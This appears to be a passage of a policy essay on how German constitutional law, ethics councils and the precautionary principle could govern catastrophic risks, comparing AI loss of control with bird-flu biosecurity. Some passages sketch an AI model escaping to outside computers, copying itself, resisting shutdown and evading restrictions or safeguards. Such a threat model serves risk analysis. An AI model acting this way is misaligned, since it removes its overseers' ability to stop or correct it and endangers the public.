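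In cases about life and death, the judges first ask whether a measure treats anyone as a mere object. If it does, the measure is unlawful, however much good it would do. If it doesn't, they ask whether the measure is proportionate, which means that it serves a legitimate aim, helps to achieve it, is no harsher than necessary, and does not impose a burden out of proportion to the benefit. Numbers and probabilities can count only in answering the second question.

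### The hijacked aircraft

A case about hijacked aircraft is the best evidence that dignity leaves no room for catastrophic risk. In January 2003, an armed man circled Frankfurt's banking district in a hijacked light aircraft. The Bundestag later passed an Aviation Security Act that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a plane if hijackers meant to kill people with it. The Federal Constitutional Court declared this power void in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*. It held that the state would treat the passengers and crew as mere objects of a rescue operation if it killed them to save others.

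The judges rejected four arguments for the power:

- Passengers consent to the risk when they board. The judges called this "an entirely preposterous fiction".
- The passengers are doomed anyway. The constitution protects a life however little of it is left, and officials on the ground can rarely be sure that nobody will be saved.
- The passengers have become part of the weapon. This treats people as things.
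- The state must protect the people on the ground. It must, but only by means that the constitution allows.

The judges did not compare the number of people on board with the number on the ground. A critic could conclude that dignity is the wrong principle for catastrophic risk. The passengers were identifiable, while nobody can name the victims of a future AI disaster. If the state may not weigh lives against each other, it can't justify a sacrifice today on the grounds that more people will be saved later. And a rule under which odds and numbers don't matter gives no reason to worry more about a threat to eight billion people than about a threat to eighty.

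This conclusion goes further than the judgment. The judges limited what the state may do to innocent people, but not which dangers it may investigate or prevent. They also held that dignity would not stop the state from shooting down a plane with only attackers on board, because attackers are responsible for the events they set in motion. The judges weighed the lives at stake only after settling that point, and they found the measure proportionate. Precautions against an AI catastrophe would seldom require killing anyone. A government that orders a company to test a model or halt a training run is restricting the company's business. It may do so if the restriction is proportionate, and in judging that, a threat to eight billion people does count for more than a threat to fewer.

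If an AI system that nobody could correct were running in a data centre with technicians trapped inside, and the armed forces could stop it only by bombing the building, the ban on sacrifice in the 2006 ruling would seem to forbid the bombing. But the judges left open whether people might owe their lives to the community when an attack is aimed at its "collapse and destruction", because the hijackings that the Act covered did not threaten the existence of the state. The Court has therefore not ruled on the cases where the ban on sacrifice conflicts most sharply with preventing a catastrophe.

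### Jonas and the duty that humanity continue

Kant's formula covers how people treat one another while they exist. The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas pointed out that the idea of humanity coming to an end does not contradict Kant's ethics. In *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (1979) he therefore proposed a new imperative, to act so that the effects of one's action are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life on Earth.

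The word "genuine" in Jonas's imperative rules out a future in which people survive but lose what makes them human. A painless takeover by machines that kept people fed and amused would violate the imperative, as extinction would. Jonas based it on a duty to ensure that humanity exists, not on the rights of future people, since people who don't exist can't claim anything. This duty answers the complaint that dignity covers only identifiable persons, but it rests on a claim about the worth of human existence that a sceptic can reject.

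Jonas also proposed a heuristics of fear, in which people begin with the worst distant effects a technology might have, because they often recognise what they value only when they see it threatened. He argued that if forecasts conflict and humanity as a whole is at stake, the bad forecast should carry more weight than the good one.

Malte Rehbein, a professor of digital humanities at Passau, applied this method to AI. In *Die „Asilomar AI Principles“ zu Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2018), he criticised the 23 principles from a conference the Future of Life Institute organised in California in 2017. The organisers kept only principles that at least 90% of attendees supported. A small minority could therefore block a ban on autonomous weapons, and the final text only opposed an arms race in them. Rehbein wanted the opposite rule, under which a dangerous use would need 90% support to be permitted.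 He also argued that societies must be ready to stop both the development and the use of a technology if the risk is too great, which he thought was most likely with strong AI.

Rehbein conceded that Jonas helps people decide which future to avoid but not which one to want. Jonas's method also needs a way to tell which fears deserve weight, because people can fear a disaster if advanced AI is built and another, such as an uncured plague, if it isn't. German judges developed a way to do this in cases about nuclear power.

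### Kalkar and the limits of practical reason

Germany's Basic Law requires the state to protect human dignity as well as respect it. The Federal Constitutional Court has derived from this a duty to protect people's lives against third parties, including companies. The duty is relevant to AI because private companies build most of the advanced systems.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978) concerned a fast breeder reactor, a type that can produce more nuclear fuel than it consumes, at Kalkar near the Dutch border. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued to have the reactor's building permit revoked. The judges had to decide whether the Atomic Energy Act was precise enough to allow such a reactor at all, and they upheld the Act.

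They described three levels of strictness that legislators can choose from. A law can refer to generally recognised technical rules, and then officials need only find out what most practitioners do. It can refer to the state of the art, which need not be generally recognised. Or, like the Atomic Energy Act, it can demand every precaution necessary in the light of existing scientific knowledge. At this level, if scientists consider a precaution necessary and engineers can't yet provide it, officials must refuse the licence.

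The more serious the possible harm, the lower the probability that officials may accept. Marburger (1981) found the same principle in general German public safety law, where even a remote possibility of harm can count as a danger in exceptional cases. But the judges did not demand zero risk, which would have ruled out almost every technology. Officials may rely on estimates based on practical reason. Any uncertainty beyond that threshold, called the residual risk, comes from the limits of human knowledge, and all citizens have to bear it.

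The judges gave no figure for the threshold, but they required all organs of the state to make every effort to recognise dangers in time where reasonable doubts remain. Legislators may also have to revisit their decision if new developments call it into question. The Kalkar reactor was completed but never went into operation, and politicians abandoned it in 1991.

### The end of the world in court

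In 2010 the Court applied the Kalkar standard to a case about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. A German woman living in Zurich wanted the government to limit the energy of the collider's experiments because she feared they would create small black holes that would grow and destroy the Earth, in the worst case within five years.

Officials had not ignored the fear. Lübbert (2008), in *Das LHC-Projekt am CERN*, had examined it for the Bundestag's research service. The Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), to use the Court's German name, did not dismiss it as absurd either. The judges set out what the state owes its citizens at each level of danger:

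| Danger | What the state must do |
|---|---|
| Severe harm to the life or health of many people | Act once an early tendency towards the harm is recognisable |
| Harm on an "apocalyptic" scale from a scientific project | Make sure that current science and technology practically exclude it |
| Catastrophe that scientists seriously discuss, or that experts cannot fully exclude | Take suitable precautions, or stop if the state itself takes part in the risky activity |
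| A purely hypothetical chain of events, beyond reasonable doubt | Nothing further, since this is residual risk |

The woman lost because she had not given a coherent argument that a danger existed. Most physicists ruled out even the premises of her scenario, and the few who disagreed claimed only that nobody had disproved it. The majority also pointed out that cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions in the atmosphere without harm, and that certain dense stars could not exist if small black holes could destroy celestial bodies.

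The judges held that a warning has to meet a minimum standard, because officials could not otherwise tell relevant warnings from "irrelevant hypothetical prophecies". This is close to Nordmann's objection to arguments that start with an "if" and then treat it as fact, but the judges put a heavier burden on the state as the possible harm increased.

### A frontier model under the same standard

Suppose a company wants to release an AI model more capable than any before it, and a resident of Germany asks the courts to make the government intervene. She fears that people will lose control of the model and that many will die.

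1. **A coherent account.** She has to explain how the harm could come about. She might argue that the model could gain access to computers outside the company, copy itself there, resist attempts to shut it down and then disrupt essential services. Researchers can test the early steps of this chain on existing models. If tests show that a model evades restrictions or ignores an order to stop, she has more than the black-hole plaintiff had.

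2. **Support among scientists.** An isolated warning is not enough. Leading computer scientists have warned of extinction, and the EU's code of practice requires companies that follow it to assess loss of control. Other researchers disagree, but they can't point to anything like the cosmic rays. Nature has never run the experiment.

3. **The level of harm.** For mass deaths, an early tendency should be enough to trigger the duty to protect. For human extinction, the state would have to make sure that the harm is practically excluded.

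4. **The type of uncertainty.** The Court counts uncertainty as residual risk when people cannot escape it. Much of the uncertainty about AI does not fit this description, because more testing and better tools for studying models could reduce it. Officials have a duty to exhaust the available sources of knowledge, so they shouldn't label a danger residual just because nobody has looked.

5. **The response.** The state must take suitable precautions. If it funds or orders the model itself, it may have to stop.

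She would probably still lose, because the Court finds a breach only if the state has done nothing or its measures are completely unsuitable or inadequate. The government could point to the AI Act and the code of practice. Judges do not replace an official assessment of a scientific dispute with their own, and the government need not follow every expert opinion.

The judges hold back because of the separation of powers, but an ethics council has no such reason to. It could ask directly whether a catastrophe from a given model is practically excluded on current science and, if not, which precautions are missing. If legislators adopted the Atomic Energy Act's standard for AI, officials would have to refuse a licence whenever scientists thought reliable control necessary but no company could yet provide it.

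A reactor is also easier to assess than an AI model because engineers know what a reactor is for and how its parts fail. A reactor's licence applies to one site, whereas a company can release copies of a model around the world, and no German authority could recall them all.

### Freedom over time

In March 2021 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on the Climate Change Act of 2019, which limited emissions up to 2030 but left later cuts largely unspecified. The judges objected that the Act threatened people's future freedom. It let the country use up most of its remaining carbon budget by 2030, so later governments might have to cut emissions so quickly that they would restrict almost everything people do. The judges did not find that the state had breached its duty to protect life. They gave legislators until the end of 2022 to set out the later cuts.

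The complainants who won on this point were alive, and some were young. They could sue because a present choice was already limiting their own future freedom. Unborn people have no enforceable rights, but the judges accepted that the state has a duty to protect future generations too. The Court could therefore address harms far in the future without identifying each victim.

The same reasoning could apply to dependence on AI. If a decision to save money today led essential services to rely on systems that nobody could safely switch off, it would limit what voters could decide in twenty years. This would be a loss of freedom even if no catastrophe occurred.

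A judge would find it difficult to extend the climate ruling to AI. Scientists could estimate how much carbon Germany had left to emit, but there is no comparable budget for dependence on software. The Court also relied on Article 20a of the Basic Law, which obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life for future generations but does not cover technology in general.

### Voeneky's human-rights approach

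Silja Voeneky, a professor of international law at Freiburg, helped write the German Ethics Council's 2014 opinion on biosecurity and later co-edited a handbook on responsible AI. In *Human Rights and Legitimate Governance of Existential and Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018), Voeneky asked whether human rights could be a basis for governing dangers that threaten all or most of humanity.

She concentrated on risks from scientific and technical progress. People create these risks, so they are fully responsible if the harm occurs. It seemed obvious to her that all states should prioritize such risks, but she argued that they must also govern them legitimately. The debate had produced many policy proposals but had left out the existing human-rights framework.

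Her emphasis on legitimacy matters because fear of extinction could be used to justify almost anything, including secret surveillance of every laboratory. *Human Rights, Democracy, and Legitimacy in a World of Disorder* (Voeneky and Neuman, 2018) describes one view, that laws are legitimate only if they meet minimal standards of justice. Binding human rights are an obvious candidate for those standards because most states have already accepted them by treaty.

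Voeneky also used human rights to answer some scientists' claim that "human society is incapable of defining what it wants". If binding rights can support a multilayered system of governance, that claim is much weaker. States disagree about the good life, but they have agreed in writing that nobody may arbitrarily take a person's life and that everyone is equal before the law. Engineers who say they can't align AI with human values because humans share none would have to explain why these commitments don't count as shared values.

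Under this approach, residents can invoke the right to life to demand protection from an engineered pandemic, and researchers can invoke the freedom of science against a ban that is wider than necessary. An applicant rejected by biased software can rely on the same body of law. Of the ideas in this part of the debate, Voeneky's comes closest to a common language for present harms and catastrophic risk.

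International law gave some support for extending an ethics of human dignity to catastrophic risk. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil rights, discussed both weapons of mass destruction and climate change in its guidance on the right to life. But human-rights treaties bind states rather than companies, and a state's duties mainly concern people under its own jurisdiction. If a company in one country released an AI model that killed people in a hundred others, most of the victims would have no clear claim against the government that could have prevented it.

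### Dignity and expected value

In much of the research on existential risk, actions are instead evaluated by their expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Longtermists, who regard the effects of present choices on the far future as a moral priority, often include possible future people in this calculation.

In a well-known calculation of this kind, published in 2013, Nick Bostrom assumed that at least 10<sup>16</sup> people could still live on Earth if humanity survived. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10<sup>-8</sup>, would then be worth as much as saving a hundred million lives (10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>-8</sup> = 10<sup>8</sup>).

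The two approaches often support the same policy. Extinction would kill everyone now alive, so the state has a duty to prevent it even if future people count for nothing. An official who relies on Kalkar and a longtermist could both require companies to test for loss of control and stop a release if the tests went badly.

| Choice | Dignity and the duty to protect | Expected value with future people included |
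|---|---|---|
| Kill a few innocent people to reduce a small risk of extinction | Forbidden, with the Court's open question about attacks on society itself | Could be right if the reduction is large enough |
| Cut welfare below subsistence to pay for a tiny reduction in risk | Forbidden, because the state must secure the minimum for a dignified life | Could be right |
| Accept permanent rule by a kind and competent AI | Wrong, because people would no longer govern themselves | Depends on how good people's lives would be |
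| Let humanity die out through free decisions not to have children | Nobody's rights are violated, though Jonas would object | An enormous loss |

The last column shows what the calculation alone permits. Many longtermists also accept moral limits on what people may do for the sake of a good outcome, and would reject the killing in the first row.

Expected-value calculations and the Kalkar standard both have trouble with tiny probabilities. In an expected-value calculation, a far-fetched danger can outweigh every ordinary concern if the stakes are large enough. The Kalkar standard avoids this by letting officials disregard dangers beyond the threshold of practical reason, but they can then miss small risks that add up. If a thousand laboratories each ran an independent one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe, the total risk would be about one in a thousand, and officials who judged each laboratory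 alone might disregard them all.

Dignity is also a poor guide to priorities. A minister with money for either biosecurity or AI testing has to estimate how many people each would protect and how likely each danger is. The Court leaves such choices to the government's discretion, so in practice officials have to compare these estimates, within the limits that dignity sets.

A council that rejects longtermism can still study extinction. In *Democratising Risk*, written at existential risk research centres in Oxford and Cambridge, Cremer and Kemp (2021) called on scholars to separate the ethics of extinction from the analysis of what might cause it. People who care about everyone alive today, or about human rights, could then use the same analysis as people who care mainly about the far future. Cremer and Kemp also called for a more diverse field and more democratic policy recommendations.

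### The European Group on Ethics

A body that starts from dignity does not necessarily address catastrophic risk. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies has advised the European Commission since 1991, according to TU Delft's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. Its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018) lists nine sets of principles, with human dignity first.

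The group argued that only human beings can be autonomous in the moral sense, because autonomy means setting one's own rules and goals. Machines therefore have no dignity and cannot bear responsibility. The group also argued that human dignity requires that people be able to intervene in matters that concern them. On this view, which applies the object formula to software, it is wrong to manage people as if they were objects or data, even when this is technically possible.

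The group was suspicious of deciding ethical questions by calculation. Debates about self-driving cars often focus on whom a car should hit when it cannot avoid an accident. The group wrote that this focus "invites a calculating approach" and neglects earlier questions, such as which design decisions led to the dilemma and who should settle conflicts between values. That is good advice for car makers, but it is less helpful to someone who has to decide how much effort a small chance of a very large disaster deserves.

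The statement contains much that a safety researcher could use. The group noted that systems were learning strategies their designers did not foresee, and that Google was reportedly developing AI that could build other AI better than people could. It wanted users to be able to step in and switch systems off, and developers to test safety strictly before release. It asked for precautions against misuse and special attention to weaponisation in finance, infrastructure and armed conflict. It also mentioned future generations, but in the context of environmental sustainability.

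The group wrote that the choice of which values and final goals to pursue "cannot be left to machines, no matter how powerful they are", which applies directly to loss of control. By this standard, even government by a benevolent AI would be wrong. But the group did not discuss superintelligence or human extinction, or ask what would happen if a powerful system resisted being switched off.

The group made this omission despite knowing about the debate. It described the Asilomar principles as one of the leading initiatives for responsible AI. Those principles explicitly cover superintelligence and include a warning that advanced AI could bring a profound change in the history of life on Earth.

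## A catastrophic risk before an ethics council: the 2014 biosecurity opinion

Four years before the European Group published its statement, the German Ethics Council studied a danger that could kill very large numbers of people. The federal government had requested the study after two experiments on bird flu.

### Two experiments and a request

In 2012 researchers in the Netherlands and the United States produced variants of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass through the air between ferrets. In nature H5N1 seldom infects people, and only after close contact with infected poultry or a contaminated place, but it often kills those it infects. The researchers wanted to learn which changes make the virus spread more easily between mammals, so that people would be better prepared if such changes arose naturally. They also showed that someone could deliberately make a dangerous virus more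 dangerous.

According to the Deutscher Ethikrat's *Biosicherheit* (2014), the American advisory board on biosecurity first urged the journals to leave out important methods and data. The World Health Organization (WHO) favoured full publication, with reservations, and the board agreed to it after the researchers revised their papers. Critics complained that the WHO had consulted mostly flu researchers and public-health experts, and too few security specialists. Flu researchers voluntarily paused such work in January 2012 and resumed it a year later.

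In Germany the controversy led to an appeal to Chancellor Angela Merkel, according to the Gen-ethisches Netzwerk, a group critical of genetic engineering. The council's chair, Woopen (2014), said in *Pressekonferenz zur Veröffentlichung der Stellungnahme „Biosicherheit“* that the government had asked for the opinion in July 2012. The government wanted to know whether existing laws and codes of conduct were enough, and whether they were a sufficient basis for funding such research. The council widened this into a scientific, ethical and legal study of the whole field, which it presented to the research and health ministers on 7 May 2014.

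### Accident, misuse and "research of concern"

German uses one word, *Biosicherheit*, for both biosafety and biosecurity. Biosafety is protection against accidents, such as a virus escaping from a laboratory, while biosecurity is protection against deliberate misuse of a pathogen, a toxin or the knowledge of how to make one. Germany already regulated biosafety in detail, so the council concentrated on biosecurity.

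Dual use research of concern (DURC) is life sciences research whose results others could directly misuse to harm many people's lives or health, the environment or other important interests. The word "directly" matters because almost any finding in microbiology might eventually help someone make a weapon. The council also proposed that a project count as DURC if it belonged to one of ten kinds of work, such as making a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible, and used an agent from a list of especially dangerous ones. The council left the list to a future commission, which could update it.

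The council expected fewer than ten such projects a year in Germany. It based this rough guess on a review in the United States, which had found ten, and on Germany's lower research spending. By that estimate, strict rules would affect very few scientists.

Past attacks gave little indication that terrorists could cause a pandemic. In 1984 members of a religious sect in Oregon contaminated salad bars with bacteria, and 751 people fell ill. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money, a good laboratory and trained scientists, yet its attempts to use biological weapons in the early 1990s failed. It turned to nerve gas and killed twelve people on the Tokyo underground in 1995. The anthrax attacks of 2001 in the United States killed five. Nobody had yet used a genetically modified pathogen in an attack.

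The council still took the danger seriously because some pathogens can spread around the world from a single place. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed up to 50 million people by some estimates, and American researchers had reconstructed that virus in 2005. The pandemic showed how large the harm could be, although no attacker had come close to causing harm on that scale.

### Why harm times probability was not enough

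In 2014, the Deutscher Ethikrat considered measuring risk by combining the likelihood and severity of harm, and found that this method works for accidents but not for misuse. The Data Ethics Commission later used the same method to measure the danger of algorithms.

Laboratories have experience of accidents and can simulate them, so they can estimate how likely an escape is and how much damage it would do. The damage from a deliberate release is no harder to estimate, since a virus spreads in the same way whether a careless scientist or a terrorist lets it out. The probability is harder to estimate, because terrorists may behave irrationally or deliberately do what nobody would predict from earlier attacks.

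The council then examined three rules for choosing without known probabilities, and found each of little use here:

- Treat every outcome as equally likely, as with the sides of a die. The council saw no basis for assuming this about a terrorist attack.
- Choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The council thought this justified where a catastrophe is possible, but it can lead to odd results. If two projects have almost equally bad worst cases, the rule favours the slightly safer one even when the other promises far greater benefits.
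- Choose the option that people would regret least afterwards. This requires a number for the regret, and the council doubted that anyone can put lives and health on a scale as they can money.

The council settled on a cautious form of the precautionary principle that lets the state act before scientists have proved a danger, but only if it has plausible reasons to expect serious harm. Some members wanted to go further for the most dangerous experiments and place the burden of proof on the researcher.

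### Freedom of research and the protection of life

Article 5 of Germany's Basic Law protects the freedom of science and, unlike the provisions on many other rights, does not expressly allow legislators to limit it. The state may restrict research only to protect something else that has constitutional rank, such as people's lives and health, peace, or the natural environment. The state also has a duty to protect these.

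Restricting research can also lead to deaths, so neither side automatically prevails. If nobody studies a pathogen, doctors may have no test or treatment when an attack comes. The council recorded the reply that this counts against restricting a project only if that project would improve the response to an attack, which is hard to foresee in basic research.

It also set out two views of how concrete a danger must be. On the first view, scientists are committed to seeking the truth, so only a serious and fairly concrete threat can justify a far-reaching restriction, and bioterrorism was too improbable and uncertain to qualify. On the second, the threat of attack was real and therefore concrete enough, and the constitution allows the state to put the lives of many people before research.

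The council proposed matching the measure to the danger. If there is a concrete danger that someone will use a biological weapon, the state must prevent that use. If misuse is only a general possibility, procedural rules may be enough. The council also said that parliament must decide the essential points itself when basic rights are at stake, so it wanted a law and not just a code. Funders have more freedom than legislators, because declining to pay for an experiment does not, in principle, infringe anyone's freedom of research.

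### The five recommendations

The Deutscher Ethikrat addressed its recommendations to different groups:

1. Universities should teach biosecurity to students, doctoral researchers and laboratory staff in the life sciences.
2. Universities, research institutes and learned societies should write one national code of conduct. Researchers would check whether a less risky project could reach the same goal, whether remedies exist if something goes wrong, and whether the risks are in proportion to the benefits. They would normally publish their results, but could hold them back in exceptional cases.
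3. Public and private funders should support DURC only if the lead scientist has accepted the code, and should refuse if a new DURC commission votes against the project.
4. Parliament should define DURC in law, set up the commission and oblige researchers to consult it before they start.
5. Germany should work for common international definitions and for a treaty on responsible research, with a non-binding declaration as a first step.

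The commission would include life scientists, security specialists and biosecurity experts from civil society. It would advise on publication as well as experiments, and follow up on tips from whistleblowers.

Members disagreed about how much power to give it. Silja Vöneky, presenting the recommendations at the press conference, explained that the majority wanted an advisory procedure for the time being, with a review after four years to see whether researchers should need a licence (Vöneky 2014). Some members wanted a federal agency to issue licences from the start. Some also wanted a presumption against any experiment that makes a pathogen more dangerous and so creates the risk of a serious epidemic. Such an experiment could go ahead only if it was likely to bring a direct, concrete and overriding benefit in protecting people.

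The English summary of the German Ethics Council's *Biosecurity* (2014) makes funding contingent on the commission's "approval". Under the German text, the commission would advise rather than license, though its negative advice would stop the funding. A company that paid for its own experiments would have had to consult the commission but could then have ignored its advice.

Even so, these proposals were far more specific than the council's 2023 advice on dual use in AI, because they named the people responsible, the questions they should ask and the consequence of a bad answer.

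### Self-regulation instead of a law

The DFG, Germany's largest research funder, and the Leopoldina, the country's national academy of sciences, offered an alternative. Their joint statement on scientific freedom and responsibility is dated 28 May 2014, according to the medical research association TMF (2014), and they issued it as recommendations in June. They had probably been preparing it while the council was still at work, since it came only weeks after the council's press conference.

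The German Society for Virology also published a response in June. The Nationale Forschungsplattform für Zoonosen, a research platform on diseases that pass between animals and people, followed on 17 November with its *Stellungnahme der Nationalen Forschungsplattform für Zoonosen und der AG Zoonosen und Infektionsforschung* (2014).

In the international debate that the council reviewed, flu researchers made the main scientific case against further restrictions. They argued that existing laboratory rules protected the public well enough against both the escape and the misuse of viruses. They also expected their experiments to help them judge which natural viruses might cause a pandemic, and hoped the results would help in developing vaccines. Other scientists answered that nobody can predict a pandemic from a virus's mutations, and that the experiments endangered all of humanity without any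 proven benefit. The council did not settle this dispute. It wanted the commission to judge each project, although it conceded that extra paperwork could hamper research.

The DFG and the Leopoldina set up a Joint Committee on the Handling of Security-Relevant Research in 2015. It encourages universities and institutes to create their own ethics committees (KEFs) for such research, and guides the work of these committees. A researcher with a worrying project can ask the local KEF to weigh the project's benefits against its possible misuse. The KEF then advises the researcher, who makes the decision.

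This system took up the council's proposals on awareness and self-regulation but not its proposal for binding rules. The council thought that rules written by scientists can adapt quickly and win acceptance, but can also obscure who is responsible, favour particular interests and leave gaps in control. Like most biosecurity experts, it concluded that awareness and codes were not enough, and an interview with Vöneky in *Ethikrat* was headlined "It won't work without laws".

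The Bundestag did not pass the law. Its research committee held a public discussion of scientific responsibility on 4 November 2015. For that discussion, Catenhusen (2015) recalled the government's original request in *Öffentliches Fachgespräch zum Thema „Wissenschaftliche Verantwortung“*. About ten years later, Liebert (2025) told the committee in *Stellungnahme zum Thema „Forschungssicherheit“* that dual use still mattered for its debate on research security. In December 2025 the Leopoldina's *Joint Committee on the Handling of Security-Relevant Research* still described its purpose as fostering self-governance among researchers. Without a statute, the government had no obligation to carry out the four-year review meant to show whether advice was enough.

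### What the local committees have reviewed

The newest case figures come from the Joint Committee's fifth report. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert (2024), in *Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation*, counted at least 122 local committees or similar bodies, which advise more than 300 research institutions. In four surveys covering 2016 to 2023, the committees reported at least 124 cases, nine of which they rejected outright.

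That is about fifteen cases a year for the whole country, or roughly one per committee over eight years. A committee that sees so few difficult cases has little chance to become good at judging them. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert warned that many institutions had no lasting procedure and risked losing the expertise they had gained. The council's single national commission would have seen every case in its field and could have built up experience.

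The few rejections do not show whether the system is strict or lenient. Dangerous projects may be rare, as the Joint Committee believes and the council had estimated. But the surveys count only the cases that reached a committee, so they do not show how many researchers never consulted one. A committee may also have required changes to a project without rejecting it.

### From pathogens to AI research

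The Joint Committee's remit is much wider than DURC. It covers research in any field that people could misuse to harm human dignity, life, health, freedom, property, the environment or peaceful coexistence. Such research is "of concern" if the misuse could follow directly and the damage would be significant. The Leopoldina's *Sicherheitsrelevante Forschung* (2022) introduced an update of the recommendations with questions about infectious viruses, software flaws and why people become radicalised.

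The DFG's *Security-relevant research in times of geopolitical polarisation* (2024) named generative AI alongside pathogens as research that people could use to cause harm, and the Joint Committee's fifth report discusses its new risks.

On paper, this definition brings together many of the concerns that the AI ethics and AI safety camps treat separately. A local committee could review both a face recognition method that a government might use against a minority and a model that might help someone design a toxin. But the definition covers only misuse, so it leaves out software that discriminates when an employer uses it as intended and systems that escape human control without anyone intending it.

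Suppose a university group wants to publish an AI model that designs proteins. Under the council's 2014 plan, the group would first have asked whether the project was DURC. It might not have qualified, because the group worked only with computers and handled none of the listed pathogens. But under the council's code, the researchers would still have been expected to look for comparable risks that the law did not yet cover, and to consult the commission if they found any. Under the present system, the group can ask its local committee, which may advise against publication, but the group can still publish, and nobody can recall the copies afterward.

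The local committees also advise universities and research institutes, whereas companies build most of the leading AI models. The Joint Committee has other work, too. Its mandate now runs until 2030, with added attention to the risks of international research cooperation, including espionage and foreign influence (Leopoldina, 2024). In their preface to the fifth report, the presidents of the DFG and the Leopoldina warned against giving the local committees too many new tasks.

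### Parliament's study of AI and biological weapons

The most serious German assessment of a catastrophic misuse of AI is *Biotechnologie und künstliche Intelligenz* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), which TAB wrote after the Bundestag's defence committee proposed it and the research committee commissioned it. It starts from the fear that AI could help people make biological weapons, whereas most of TAB's recent AI studies start from ordinary uses.

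TAB's analysts looked at three ways this might happen. Chatbots might give people knowledge they lack, specialised models might help them design new toxins or pathogens, and AI combined with automated laboratories might do some of the practical work. The analysts then assessed the evidence for each.

Chatbots equal or surpass human experts on several tests of relevant knowledge. Studies comparing chatbot users with people using ordinary internet search had mixed results. Several larger studies found no statistically significant improvement. In a more recent study, students with little or no background in biology did much better on test questions when they used several models together, and some matched or outperformed experts. Outsiders can hardly check many of these studies because the researchers withhold the tasks and data for security reasons.

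Answering questions also differs from working in a laboratory. In the first larger study of practical work, people with little laboratory experience did no better on basic tasks with chatbots than with conventional internet tools. TAB left open whether trained biologists would gain more or whether specialised models would change the result, and expected that researchers would need to repeat such studies. AI models improve quickly, so a finding that one generation of chatbots gives little help may not hold for the next.

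TAB divided a frightening claim into parts that researchers can test and reported where the evidence was weak. It did not dismiss the danger, but it also did not assume that a model that passes a biology exam can help a terrorist obtain a weapon.

### What AI shares with the bird flu case

The 2014 opinion shows that a council of philosophers, theologians, lawyers and doctors can study mass death in detail and make practical proposals to prevent it, so an inability to do such work does not explain the council's silence on catastrophic AI risk. Several features of the bird flu case made this work easier, and AI has only some of them.

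| | Bird flu research | AI that helps people make biological weapons | Loss of control over AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Two experiments in 2012 | Tests of AI models, with mixed results | AI agents that evade restrictions |
| Political request | From the government to the Ethics Council | From the defence committee, answered by TAB | None to the Ethics Council |
| Who would cause the harm | Terrorists or other criminals | Terrorists or other criminals | Possibly nobody who intends it |
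| Where the work happens | A few laboratories | Companies and research institutes, with users everywhere | Mainly a few companies outside Germany |
| Precedent for the scale | The 1918 pandemic | The 1918 pandemic | None |

The government's request was probably the main reason the council examined a catastrophic risk in 2014. The public dispute over the bird flu experiments had gone on for months before the government wrote to the council, which had not taken up the subject on its own initiative. The request that led to the 2023 opinion on AI was not about disasters. TAB studied AI and biological weapons because politicians responsible for defence wanted to know about the subject.

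The council could have applied its 2014 reasoning to AI-assisted weapons in its 2023 opinion without changing its theory of action, because a terrorist who uses a chatbot is still a human who acts intentionally and is responsible.

Loss of control over an AI system is harder to classify because it falls between biosafety and biosecurity. It resembles an accident, since nobody need intend the harm. But assessors can estimate the risk of laboratory accidents partly because a virus does not plan how to escape containment. An AI system that pursues a goal might find ways around its safeguards, so records of past failures could be as poor a guide to its behaviour as they are to a terrorist's. The council gave up on calculating probabilities for misuse because intelligent opponents adapt, and the same reason applies here whether or not the AI system has a mind.

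The small number of DURC projects also has a partial counterpart in AI. Millions of people use AI, but few companies can train the most advanced models. A rule limited to those companies would affect very few developers, as the council's proposed law would have affected very few biologists. But Germany can regulate experiments in its own laboratories much more easily than training in another country.

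In 2014 the council formulated a standard that fits loss of control over AI. It held that one course of action is safer than another if people can better foresee, control and reverse its consequences. It also held that research or technology that people cannot control by technical means is not morally justifiable. By that standard, before releasing an AI model, a company would have to show that it can stop the model, even if nobody would ever misuse it.

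## The precautionary principle as a common rule for both kinds of risk

The precautionary principle, which the German Ethics Council adopted in a cautious form in 2014, lets a government act against a serious possible harm before anyone has proved that the harm exists or how large it is. It might serve as a common rule for biased software and loss of control over AI. Applying it does not require the probabilities that the Data Ethics Commission's risk scale relies on, and officials and judges have decades of practice with it.

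### From German environmental law to the EU treaties

German law had long let officials act against a danger, meaning a situation likely to cause harm if nobody intervened. This was little help against air pollution, because the damage came from thousands of chimneys and nobody could trace it to any one of them. The Federal Immission Control Act of 1974 therefore imposed a duty of *Vorsorge*, or precaution, on operators of large plants, even when officials could not show that a particular plant was dangerous. In 1983, when many Germans feared that their forests were dying, the government used this duty to make power stations cut their sulphur emissions, although scientists still disagreed about the cause of the forest damage.

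The precautionary principle spread through international conferences on the North Sea in the 1980s. According to *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle* (Garnett and Parsons, 2017), it entered EU law with the Maastricht Treaty of 1992. The provision is now Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which bases environmental policy on the principle without defining it. France added the principle to its constitution in 2005.

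In practice, the EU also applies the principle to food, consumer policy and the health of people, animals and plants, as EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle* explains. This range fits catastrophic risk better than it fits discrimination. A pandemic started with the help of AI would harm human health, while a welfare program that singles out immigrants mainly violates their rights. A court could extend the principle to rights, but that would be a new use of it.

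### Harm, evidence and response

Any version of the precautionary principle has three parts: how bad the possible harm must be, how much evidence of it is needed, and what people may or must do in response. Philosophers and lawyers sometimes call these parts the "tripod". The Swedish philosopher Per Sandin counted 19 versions in 1999, and three of the best known show how much the parts can vary.

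| Version | Harm | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration, 1992 | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Less than full scientific certainty | Do not use uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread Statement, 1998 | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | Some links between cause and effect may be unproven | Take precautions, and make those who want the activity prove it safe |
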